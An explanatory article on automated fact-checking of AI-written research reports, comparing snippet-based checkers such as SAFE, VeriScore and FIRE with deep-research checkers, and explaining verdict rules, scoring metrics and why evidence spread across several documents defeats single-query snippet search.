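# Snippet-based and deep-research fact-checking: verifying claims whose evidence is spread across documents

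## Claims, evidence and what counts as support

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether evidence supports the statements in a text. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into choosing which statements to check, finding evidence for or against them, and giving a verdict. Professional fact-checkers can spend hours or days on a single claim. Much of the recent work on automated fact-checking concerns text written by language models, including deep research reports, which are long, cited surveys that an AI system compiles after searching the web. There are two broad kinds of checker for such text. A snippet-based checker searches the web for each claim and judges it from the short extracts on the results page. A deep-research checker reads whole documents over several rounds of search before it judges the claim.

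*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a sentence to check, taken from an AI-written report on how to evaluate long answers. According to the sentence, DeepResearcher, a research agent from 2025, "uses open-domain multi-hop QA sets (NQ, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, etc.)" as its tests, and a language model grades the answers. QA stands for question answering, and a multi-hop question requires facts from more than one passage.

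The DeepResearcher paper supports most of this sentence. DeepResearcher's developers used all three question sets and a language model as the grader. But the label "multi-hop" does not fit NQ (Natural Questions), which researchers generally treat as a set of single-fact questions. A checker that reads only the DeepResearcher paper could easily miss this error, because the evidence is in the literature on NQ. The human annotator marked the sentence as contradicted, but the deep-research checker that Huang and colleagues built marked it as supported.

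### From sentences to verdicts

A claim is a statement in a text that evidence could show to be true or false. Many sentences contain no claims. Guo and colleagues give the examples "cubist art is beautiful", which is a matter of taste, and "I woke up at 7 am today", for which nobody can collect the evidence. Huang and colleagues also exclude plans for future work and sentences that only announce the next section.

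An atomic claim states a single fact. A language model usually extracts these claims from longer sentences. From the DeepResearcher sentence, for example, it might extract that the tests included Natural Questions, that Natural Questions is multi-hop, and that a model graded the answers. Splitting sentences this way makes errors easier to locate, but some sentences lose the connection between their facts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which introduced a snippet-based checker of the same name, discusses the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. One can confirm both the victory and the reputation without knowing whether the first solidified the second. Partly to avoid such errors, Huang and colleagues give one verdict per sentence, though their rules still work through the claims inside it.

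A document is a whole source, such as a web page or journal article. A span is a continuous stretch of text in a document, such as a phrase or sentence. A snippet is the one or two lines of a web page that a search engine shows in its results. The judge is the language model that reads the claim and the collected evidence and gives the verdict.

Huang and colleagues use the following rules for a sentence:

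- Supported: at least one source backs every factual claim in the sentence, directly or by valid inference, and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part.
- Contradicted: a reliable source refutes at least one claim in the sentence, and no equally strong evidence supports that claim.
- Inconclusive: no claim meets the test for contradicted, but at least one remains open, because evidence is missing, the inference is speculative, or sources conflict without a clear resolution.

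A sentence counts as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported, which puts long sentences at a disadvantage. If a sentence holds five atomic claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, the chance that the whole sentence is supported is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The verdict also ignores severity, so a question set mislabelled in a parenthesis counts the same as an invented trial result. A report's share of unsupported sentences will therefore include some whose only flaws are trivial.

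Contradicted claims are harder to tell apart from inconclusive ones than they seem. In *FEVER*, a collection of 185,445 claims written from Wikipedia, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) advised annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. Similarly, *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its judge never to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, a judge tends to mark such claims as errors, which inflates the count of false claims.

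Search results seem to rarely contradict a claim outright. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims from model-written text against search results, and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, they merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single class, "unsupported". Huang and colleagues do the same when they score checkers. This label is easy to misread as "false", but the search results did not settle 135 of the 144 unsupported claims (94%, calculated from the published counts). *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) treats whether the evidence suffices as a separate question from whether the claim is true.

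Checkers also differ in how they handle sources that disagree. Song and colleagues call a claim inconclusive if some results support a part of it and others contradict that same part, and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses much the same rule. *OpenFC* (2026) has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. Huang and colleagues use the credibility of the sources to settle the conflict where possible. Scores from these systems are therefore not strictly comparable, even where the labels have the same names.

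### Checking the citation and checking the truth

Whether a cited source supports a claim is a different question from whether the claim is true given all the evidence, and some well-known evaluations address only the first. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tells annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. *RARR* (2022) counts a sentence as attributed if any piece of evidence supports it, even when another piece contradicts it.

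Huang and colleagues give an example of a false claim that passes the citation check. An AI-written report stated that some research proposes training dedicated reward models (models that learn to predict human preferences) to evaluate long texts. The paper it cited does describe earlier work this way, but that description is wrong. The earlier work used existing language models as judges and did not train a reward model.

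The reverse also happens. A report on HIV prevention cited a company press release for the claim that 75% of US participants in the PILLAR trial (2024) preferred an injectable drug to daily pills. The press release mentions neither the trial nor the figure, so it does not support the claim. It is less clear whether the claim is false. The annotator marked it contradicted, partly because the trial was not due to finish until December 2025 and could not have had final results in 2024. But interim results could have been available, and the figure's absence from the press release does not refute it. Based on the reasons given, "inconclusive" seems the safer verdict. Even careful expert annotators need some judgement to distinguish missing evidence from contrary evidence.

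In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations that 14 language models put into research reports. Among the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the cited page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. They call this last figure factual accuracy, but it measures citation support, so a true claim fails if its link is wrong, and a false claim passes if it was copied from an inaccurate page.

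Citation checking takes less work than truth checking because the document to read is already known, and it is the right test for someone who wants to follow up the references. Huang and colleagues argue that it is not enough for research reports, because it skips every claim without a citation and treats support from one text as if it were scientific consensus. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *CompareDR*, checking the cited pages first and searching further if needed. Truth checking is also limited, because many systems never assess the evidence itself. For this reason, Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

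### Where the evidence can lie

Sometimes one passage settles the claim, but the snippet leaves it out. For example, a language model graded DeepResearcher's answers, a detail that a paper may give only once, in its description of the experiments. A search result could easily show the title and a line of the abstract instead, but anyone who opens the paper can find the passage.

In other cases the evidence is spread across one document. One report in Huang and colleagues' collection claimed that positive emotions such as hope correlated with students' engagement (r = 0.798) while negative emotions reduced participation. The correlation is in the study, but the study treated achievement emotions as a single construct and did not separate positive from negative ones. The claim would look right to a checker who saw only the number. The checker also needs the description of what the researchers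 measured, which in most papers is pages away from the result.

The evidence for a claim can also be spread across several documents. Thorne and colleagues give the example of the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another lists that county as the most populous. The county is a bridge fact, meaning that the claim does not name it but a checker must find it before searching for the next piece of evidence. In FEVER, 16.82% of claims need several sentences combined, and 12.15% have evidence from more than one page. Those claims are short and come from encyclopedia introductions, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to research reports.

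Claims about a whole literature are the hardest to check. A report on construction scheduling called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, "the most promising approach for dynamic and stochastic environments". The annotator read recent surveys, which describe real strengths of reinforcement learning, such as fast decisions after training. But metaheuristics (general-purpose search procedures) and hybrid methods are still widely recognised as state of the art, and there are few systematic head-to-head comparisons, so the verdict was inconclusive.

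No set of spans settles a claim like this. A sentence in one survey that praises reinforcement learning shows what that survey's authors think, but the claim ranks the method above every rival. A checker therefore has to weigh the rivals too, and notice that most of the comparisons that would decide the matter are missing. Song and colleagues had the same difficulty with the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge, because a reader would have to infer it from a large body of documents.

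Distributed evidence is evidence that establishes a claim only when someone combines passages from several places, in one document or many. Whether a claim needs it depends partly on what others have already written. If a web page states that the riots took place in the country's most populous county, that one passage is enough. An authoritative, up-to-date review of scheduling methods might be enough for the reinforcement-learning claim, but the annotator looked for one and didn't find it. Claims at the edge of a field are less likely to have a single source that establishes them.

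### Scoring a checker

Suppose a checker judges ten claims whose correct labels are known. The numbers are invented.

| | Checker's verdict: supported | Checker's verdict: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really supported | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Really unsupported | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

- Precision is the share of the claims a checker calls supported that really are: 6/8, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of the really supported claims that a checker calls supported: 6/7, or 86%.
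- The false support rate is the share of the really unsupported claims that a checker wrongly calls supported: 2/3, or 67%.
- The base rate is the share of all the claims that are really supported: 7/10, or 70%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims (6/7) and on unsupported claims (1/3): about 60%.

Precision and recall both look respectable here, even though the checker accepted two of the three bad claims. Plain accuracy doesn't reveal this either. The checker is right on seven of the ten claims, but so is a program that always answers "supported". That program's balanced accuracy is 50%.

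Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are supported. If the same checker is used on a worse text, with 7 supported and 21 unsupported claims, and its recall and false support rate stay the same, it confirms 6 supported claims and 14 unsupported ones. Its precision falls from 75% to 30%.

Plain accuracy can mislead on real test sets. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, which has four possible verdicts. Of these claims, 66 were refuted, so always answering "refuted" would score 66%, slightly more than the paper's reference system, which scored 65.0%. But the system's balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the four verdicts, was 57.6%, while always answering "refuted" would score 25% (one verdict right out of four, a calculation the paper does not give).

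Recall in the list above describes verdicts, but researchers also use the word for the share of relevant evidence that a search finds. Thorne and colleagues compared their ordinary annotators with experts who searched all of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit, and the ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence. Such a percentage can mislead when the evidence is spread across documents, because finding one of the two Rodney King passages gives a recall of 50% but no basis for a verdict. Thorne and colleagues therefore give credit only for a complete set of the necessary sentences. Pavlíček and colleagues define this condition formally, with recovery equal to 1 if at least one acceptable evidence set A lies wholly within the passages found, P (that is, A ⊆ P), and 0 otherwise. It is hard to see how to apply this to the scheduling claim, because nobody could list its acceptable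 sets.

Factual recall is the share of the relevant facts that an answer contains, so it measures the text and not the checker. If an answer consists of one true sentence and the checker confirms it, the checker's recall is 100%, but the answer's factual recall may be close to zero. Song and colleagues approximate factual recall by dividing the number of supported claims in an answer by the median number of claims that a group of models produced in that domain, capped at 1. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that this target depends on the models under test, and instead build a list of reference facts from retrieved documents. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o-mini's answers had a factual precision of 33.4% and a factual recall of 7.2%.

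## How a snippet-based checker works

The snippet-based design grew out of attempts to measure factual precision, the share of a text's claims that evidence supports. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured it in biographies written by language models. The paper's program, also called FActScore, splits a biography into atomic claims, finds Wikipedia passages for each one, has a language model judge whether they support the claim, and reports the share of claims that pass. Most later systems replaced Wikipedia with Google but kept the order of the steps.

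The best-known of these are SAFE, from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024); VeriScore, from Song and colleagues; Factcheck-GPT, from *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023); and FIRE, from the paper of the same name (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024).

| System | What the judge reads | Where the query comes from | Output for each claim |
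|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Wikipedia passages | No web query; a retrieval model picks the passages | True or false |
| SAFE | Google snippets | A language model writes a fixed number of queries, one after another | Supported, not supported or irrelevant |
| VeriScore | Title, snippet and link of up to ten Google results | The claim itself is the query | Supported or unsupported |
| Factcheck-GPT | The five best passages from web pages | A language model writes several queries | True, false or not enough evidence, plus a correction |
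| FIRE | Google snippets, if it searches at all | A language model writes a query only when it is unsure | True or false |

FActScore and Factcheck-GPT are borderline cases because their judges receive passages taken from full pages rather than search snippets. Huang and colleagues still group Factcheck-GPT with the snippet-based checkers, which seems reasonable because its judge also receives only a few short extracts, without the surrounding documents.

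### Splitting the text into claims

A snippet-based checker splits sentences into separate facts because a sentence often contains both correct and incorrect ones. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences had both supported and unsupported facts. A checker that gives such a sentence a single verdict must either reject it for one unsupported fact or use a label like "partly supported", which different annotators may apply differently.

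Nobody has settled how small a claim should be. One of Wang and colleagues' examples, a sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and therefore has no king, could be checked as one claim or as two. In practice, ChatGPT usually split a sentence into as many claims as human annotators did. It produced the same number for 211 of 277 sentences, more for 48 and fewer for 18.

Splitting a text too finely distorts its score, because the text gets separate credit for overlapping claims. SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting instructions, and Song and colleagues found that it split a passage about Longwood House into four such claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. SAFE also extracted the trivial claim "3.2 is a number".

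VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle. Its instructions define such a claim as a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place, and the model skips advice, fiction and opinion. Three annotators compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). But they were asked to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what Song and colleagues had designed their extractor to produce, so the result is weaker evidence about which list leads to better verdicts.

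FIRE has no splitting step and starts from claims that another program has already extracted.

### Making each claim understandable alone

A checker that searches the whole web must first replace the pronouns in a claim with the names they refer to. For example, a search for "It does not have a king" is useless without "Canada" in place of "it". FActScore can skip this step because it checks every claim about a person against that person's Wikipedia article.

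SAFE sends each claim back to a language model to replace vague references and then to decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues estimated that the instructions for these two steps alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims at GPT-4's 2024 prices. The relevance check also discards some relevant claims. In a small trial on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant, or about 13 claims (0.11 × 211 × 0.58, calculated from the published figures).

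VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in one step. The model receives the sentence, up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the question the text answers, if there is one. This takes less computation, but the model may miss a name or date that appeared only much earlier in the text.

Some references are hard to resolve even with the context at hand. Wang and colleagues discuss a sentence from an answer about Canada that says Elizabeth II is also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. To check the sentence on its own, one has to work out that "other" excludes Canada and rewrite the claim as 16 realms including Canada. In other cases, the missing detail is nowhere in the text. Song and colleagues' annotators could not settle a claim that a journal published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019, because nothing identified the review.

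### Searching for evidence

To check the claim that DeepResearcher's tests included Natural Questions, VeriScore would use that sentence, unchanged, as its search query. This is simple and needs no extra call to a language model, but the claim may not contain the words needed to find the evidence. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A page describing Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim doesn't include the word "Hawaii".

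SAFE's model writes each search query after seeing the results of earlier ones. For the DeepResearcher claim, it might start with the system's name and "evaluation datasets", then try a narrower query. Factcheck-GPT also uses a model to write queries, but it opens the pages Google returns, splits them into passages and keeps the five that best match the claim.

Song and colleagues measured how useful each search result was to the annotators who checked VeriScore's claims. The first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, the sixth to ninth between 27.0% and 29.2%, and the tenth 13.3%. These rates suggest that it may be useful to read well past the first few results, and perhaps to stop at nine.

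Wang and colleagues' annotators settled 439 of 661 claims from the five passages the software picked. They had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222, and 125 of those turned out to be true. A checker that treats missing evidence as a failure would have rejected many true claims.

FIRE differs from the others in how it decides when to stop. Let *c* be the claim, *E* the evidence found so far and *k* what the language model already knows from its training. At each step the model computes

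f(c, E, k) = an answer, if the model is confident; a new search query, if it is not.

*E* is empty at first, so the model makes its first decision using only *k* and may answer without searching. If it does search, the new snippets are added to *E* and the model decides again. After a set number of searches, it has to answer with what it has. SAFE, by contrast, runs the same number of searches for every claim, regardless of difficulty.

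This saves a lot of money. When Xie and colleagues ran both systems with GPT-4o-mini on 559 claims, model calls and searches cost a total of $3.36 for SAFE and $0.34 for FIRE (summed from the published costs), and accuracy was similar. On another set of claims, forcing FIRE to search at least once raised its search costs from $0.44 to $0.83 without making it more accurate.

The model can be confident and wrong. Xie and colleagues examined 135 errors and traced 16 to false facts in the model's memory and 30 to external evidence that was missing, incomplete or inaccurate. Memory is presumably less reliable for claims about recent research, since a model cannot have learned about papers that appeared after its training.

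It is unclear how much a second search helps when the first one fails. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a single search with a FIRE-style procedure that allows one more. With the second search allowed, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 claims from AVeriTeC but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 claims from ClimateCheck. These changes amount to six more correct claims on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck (calculated from the percentages), which is too few to show much. The second search also returned eight passages where the single search returned three, so any gain might come from the extra text. When the same model received the correct evidence, its accuracy was 87.3% on the AVeriTeC claims and 70.9% on the ClimateCheck claims.

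### Judging the claim

FActScore's judge gets the retrieved passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. VeriScore's rule is more explicit. It treats a claim *c* as a set of parts *p*, such as who did something, when and where. The claim is supported if, for every part, at least one search result supports it and none contradicts it:

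for all p in c: some e in E supports p, and no e in E contradicts p.

The design allows the judge to combine evidence from different snippets, as long as all of it is in the snippets. For example, one snippet can support the date in a claim and another the place.

Factcheck-GPT labels each passage separately as fully supporting the claim, partly supporting it, refuting it or being irrelevant. For example, a passage that calls Elon Musk the CEO of SpaceX partly supports a claim that he is its founder, CEO and chief engineer. If the claim turns out to be false, Factcheck-GPT deletes it, or removes or replaces the wrong part. A language model then works the corrected claims back into the original answer.

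None of these judges requires the source to use the same words as the claim. VeriScore accepted a claim that Indigenous women in Australia "were not fully enfranchised until much later" because a snippet dated their enfranchisement to 1962, six decades after that of other women. Huang and colleagues say snippet-based checkers do poorly on research reports because the claims there "rarely have a single verbatim supporting span". That phrase describes the evidence these checkers depend on, a short passage that states the claim more or less outright, rather than a rule that the judge accepts only literal matches.

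Judges sometimes behave as if they had such a rule. In one of Xie and colleagues' cases, the model rejected a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the name in the evidence was "Word-Cross Puzzle". *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows a specialised judge rejecting the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. Judges also often make the opposite mistake. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, most of its errors came from accepting unsupported facts.

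### Combining the verdicts into a score

FActScore's score for a text is the fraction of its claims that the source supports. A language model's score is the average over its texts, excluding prompts it declined to answer. This scoring assumes that it is beyond debate whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions roughly hold there. The assumptions fit a research report much less well, since its sources often disagree and some of its claims matter far more than others.

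To avoid rewarding very short texts, SAFE and VeriScore use a score called F1@K, which combines this share (P) with factual recall (R). If *S* is the number of supported claims, *C* the number of all claims and *K* the target number for a full answer, then

P = S / C,  R = min(S / K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

If an answer makes 20 claims, 15 of them are supported, and *K* is 25, then P is 0.75, R is 0.60 and F1@K is about 0.67. If *K* were 15, the same answer would score 0.86. In Song and colleagues' tests, *K* ranged from 11 to 32, depending on the kind of text.

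A checker can estimate a system's overall score accurately while misjudging individual facts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The best versions of Min and colleagues' program came within two percentage points of the human score for each of the three systems they tested, but random verdicts would have missed the score of one of those systems, InstructGPT, by only 7.5 points. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but it wrongly accepted facts more often than it wrongly rejected them, so the smaller model's total was sometimes closer to the human score. Wrong verdicts may not matter to someone ranking language models, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know which sentences in a report to fix.

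To compare these checkers with systems that judge whole sentences, Huang and colleagues had to convert the verdicts. They counted a sentence as unsupported if the checker rejected any atomic claim in it, which compounds the checker's mistakes in sentences with several claims. On research reports, the best of the four snippet-based checkers they tested judged 58.5% of sentences correctly. Some of the checkers' weakness on these reports may come from the conversion rather than the search.

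### Why the design took hold

Cost was one reason to automate the checking. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography to have freelancers check the facts, of which there were 26 to 41 on average, depending on the model that wrote the biography. That is about 10 to 15 cents per fact. They then used their program to score 6,500 texts, which they estimated would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

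Wei and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence that a cheap automatic check was good enough. They compared SAFE's verdicts with crowd workers' labels for the same claims and found that the two agreed 72% of the time. They also reviewed 100 of the disputed claims and judged SAFE right in 76% of them. SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than the crowd workers. If both were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would have been about 93% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76). The true figure is probably lower, because SAFE and the crowd workers must sometimes have made the same mistake.

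This is a good result, but the material was easy. As Song and colleagues point out, all the claims in the comparison came from FActScore's biographies, even though Wei and colleagues went on to use SAFE on 38 topics. Biographies consist mostly of short facts about one person. The human annotators had also checked the claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web, so they may sometimes have disagreed because they read different sources.

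The standard test sets rewarded the same approach. To build FEVER, Thorne and colleagues showed annotators one sentence from a Wikipedia introduction, along with the opening sentences of the pages it linked to, and had them write claims containing a single piece of information. The annotators then altered some of the claims, such as by negating them or swapping a name. Since most claims started from one sentence, one sentence is usually enough to check them. Thorne and colleagues report that about 17% of the claims need more than one evidence sentence and about 12% need more than one page.

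Other papers give a figure of 87%, but not always for the same measure. Aly and Vlachos (2022), in *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification*, report it as the share of FEVER claims that need only one sentence of evidence. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart to FEVER, cites earlier work and gives 87% as the share that need only one page. The second reading fits the original figures better.

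Rao and Callison-Burch found a pattern similar to FEVER's in nine more recent datasets, in which a model receives a document and must decide whether it supports a claim. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 where its verdict matched the official label. They also read 1,000 of the explanations and sorted the reasoning into six types. The most common by far was direct extraction, or finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim. Combining several pieces of information was rare overall, though about half the examples in one dataset of news summaries needed it. Checking a claim step by step was rarer still, at most about 0.9% in any dataset.

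These results probably understate how often the examples need harder reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped the fifth of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label. Some of those labels may be wrong, but the dropped examples are also likely to include the hard ones. A model's written explanation also may not accurately reflect how it reached its verdict or what the example required. And because the datasets supply the document, they do not test search.

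Some of the claims commonly used to test fact-checkers hardly need evidence. Xie and colleagues ran FIRE with GPT-4o on three sets of claims, with and without search, and measured how well it identified false claims by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Without search, F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.57 on one set but rose slightly on the other two, from 0.63 to 0.65 and from 0.68 to 0.71.

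## Why snippet search misses evidence that is spread out

Snippet-based checkers do best on claims that a single sentence can settle. Pavlíček and colleagues use an invented claim to show a harder case: "The founder of Acme was born in France". It takes three passages to establish it:

- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

Checking this claim requires all three passages. A checker has to find them and pass them to the judge, which then has to combine them.

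### Passages that don't resemble the claim

Search systems mostly rank passages by how closely they resemble the query, in wording or in meaning. BM25, a standard word-based method, scores a passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. If the query is the claim itself, as in VeriScore, "Mira founded Acme" should rank well because few passages mention Acme. But "Alder is a city in France" shares only one content word with the claim, "France", as do millions of other passages, and nothing in the claim distinguishes Alder from any other French town.

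A search for "Alder" would find the passage at once, but Alder is a bridge fact that the checker can only learn from the passage about Mira's birth. To look for that passage, it first needs Mira's name, which is in the passage about the founding of Acme. The checker therefore can't write the next query until the previous search has succeeded.

*Graph-based Retrieval for Claim Verification over Cross-Document Evidence* (Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2021) gives a real example: the claim that the Beatles were formed in England. One Wikipedia page says the band was formed in Liverpool, and another says Liverpool is in England. The Liverpool page matches the wording of the claim no better than the page of any other English city. People hardly notice the gap because they already know where Liverpool is. A language model can also supply this fact, so a judge allowed to use background knowledge needs only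 the Beatles page. Background knowledge won't fill the gap when the claim depends on an obscure town or a paper published last month.

Mongiovì and Gangemi tested several ways of collecting evidence for FEVER claims that need more than one page. Reading only the pages about things named in the claim gave complete evidence for 39.7% of the claims. Adding every sentence that mentioned one of those things raised this to 78.7%, but left an average of 333 sentences from about 250 pages to read. Their method, which looks for names that connect the ones in the claim, found complete evidence for 70.2% and returned about 129 sentences. These percentages exclude claims with fewer than two identifiable names and claims with very common names. By comparison, VeriScore's judge receives at most ten snippets of a line or two each.

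False claims are even harder to check because the false part can mislead the search. Aly and Vlachos give the example of a claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The host was Seth Meyers, who was born in 1973 but is American. The words "Iraqi comedian" pull the search towards pages about Iraqi comedians instead of the page about Meyers, which is needed to check the claim. Similarly, if the Acme claim had "Spain" in place of "France", the query would no longer share any content words with the Alder passage.

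Aly and Vlachos also measured BM25's recall, the share of the needed evidence that appeared in its top five results. It was 66% over all FEVER claims but only 15% for claims that need two documents. Their own system chooses each additional document based on the sentences it has already found. On the two-document claims, its recall rose from 36% after the first search to 71% after the later ones.

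SAFE and FIRE also write new queries after reading earlier results. They could search for Acme's founder, then Mira's birthplace, then Alder. On a chain this short, they may well succeed from snippets alone. VeriScore sends only one query per claim, so it needs luck or a page that already connects the facts. Bridge facts are therefore more of a problem for searching only once than for relying on snippets.

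A passage can also get lost after the search finds it. In the systems that Pavlíček and colleagues compare, the judge reads at most eight passages. Whenever new candidates arrive, the program chooses the eight again by comparing all the candidates with the original claim, so a new passage can push out one that the judge needs. The Alder passage would be at particular risk because it looks so little like the claim.

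### How the chances multiply

Suppose a checker finds each of the three Acme passages with probability 0.8, and that finding one makes it neither more nor less likely to find the others. The chance of finding all three is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. A search that looks good when tested on single passages would leave the judge with incomplete evidence for almost half of such claims. With five passages, the chance falls to 33%.

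The independence assumption is rarely quite right. If the founding of Acme and Mira's birth are on the same page, a checker that finds one will probably find the other, and the overall chance is higher. Bridge facts usually make it lower. Let A be finding the passage on the founding, B the passage on Mira's birth and C the passage on Alder. Without any assumption about independence,

P(all three) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

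A checker that searches step by step might keep each of these factors at 0.8, which again gives 51%. A checker that uses only the claim as its search query can't search for the name Mira even after finding it, so B and C remain hard to find. If its three factors were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 (invented numbers), its chance of finding everything would be 2.4%.

If the checker searched twice for each passage and the two attempts were independent, it would find each passage with probability 0.96 and all three with probability 0.88. The real gain from a second search is probably smaller, since a second query often fails for the same reason as the first.

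### Claims that need two, three or four articles

The classic measurements come from HoVer, a collection of 26,171 claims described in *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020). It began with claims that need two Wikipedia articles to verify. Annotators then made some of them harder by replacing a name with a description taken from another article. One original claim is that Patrick Carpentier races a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006. The three-article version replaces his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". A four-article version also replaces the name of the car with "The model of car Trevor Bayne drives".

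Jiang and colleagues ran a simple word-matching search on the supported claims and counted how often the results included every article needed.

| Articles needed | All in the top 5 results | All in the top 100 results | Top 100 if the chances were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 39% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 16% | 64% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated by assuming that the search finds each article with probability 0.89, the square root of 0.80. The real figures are far lower, and the way annotators wrote the claims explains much of the difference. Each replacement adds an article to find and removes the name that would have led to another one. Carpentier's page, for example, is hard to find without his name. Claims in ordinary text are not written to be difficult in this way, so the drop may be less steep for them.

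The sharp drop was in search performance. When the judge received all the correct evidence, its accuracy was similar whether a claim needed two articles (79.8%), three (83.5%) or four (78.6%). The full system both found evidence from every necessary article and gave the right verdict for only 14.9% of claims, while people managed 81% on a sample of 100.

Better search methods soon recovered most of this loss. In a comparison by Aly and Vlachos, BM25 had 40% recall in its top 100 results across all supported HoVer claims. Their own system reached 82%, and Baleen, a 2021 system, reached 92%. The latter two systems use the text they have already found to choose the next document.

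Recent systems still give worse verdicts on claims that need more articles. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Its system scored 69.3 on claims that need two articles, 64.0 on three and 61.0 on four. Four rival systems scored 67.9 to 71.8 on two-article claims and 54.9 to 59.2 on four-article claims. Random guessing would score about 50. All five systems used DeepSeek-Coder, an older open model, so a current model would probably do better. The paper's own system searches only for names that appear in the claim, so it has no direct way to look up a bridge fact.

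Frontier models also struggle with long chains of linked look-ups, even when they can open whole documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. With irrelevant files mixed in, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions that needed two linked look-ups, but 38% to 71% of those that needed five. Their average fell from 97% to 57% (calculated from the published figures).

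But the average also fell from 100% to 66% when the folder held only the relevant files, so most of the difficulty at five look-ups came from something other than picking out the right files. HoVer's judge received the exact sentences it needed, while these models still had to find the relevant sentences inside the files and work out how they fitted together. The study is small, with only seven questions at five look-ups, and it tests question answering, not claim checking. Sánchez also found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the automatic grader works.

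Searching for longer can also reduce accuracy. In *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025), accuracy on HoVer was best when the number of search rounds equaled the number of articles needed to check the claim, which ranged from two to four. Accuracy fell with fewer rounds because evidence was missing, and with more rounds because irrelevant text interfered. Outside a test set, a checker doesn't know in advance how many rounds a claim needs.

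### What a snippet leaves out

A search can find the right page but return a snippet that omits the evidence needed to check a claim. Suppose Mira's birthplace appears only in a table beside her biography. If the snippet comes from the opening sentence, the checker might reject a true claim about where she was born. Or suppose the main text says she was born in Alder, but a footnote adds that some records place her birth across the border. Without the footnote, the checker will accept a doubtful claim.

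Some claims depend heavily on tables. FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, uses whole Wikipedia pages including their tables, and Aly and Vlachos report that only about 41% of its claims rest on sentences alone. Because the dataset was designed to include tables, that share is probably different for claims in ordinary text.

Wu and colleagues designed CompareDR to avoid this kind of loss. When the model extracts a claim from a table row, it must also record any notes that apply to the whole table. When it checks a claim, it may not use search snippets as evidence, and it must keep dates, denominators and conditions.

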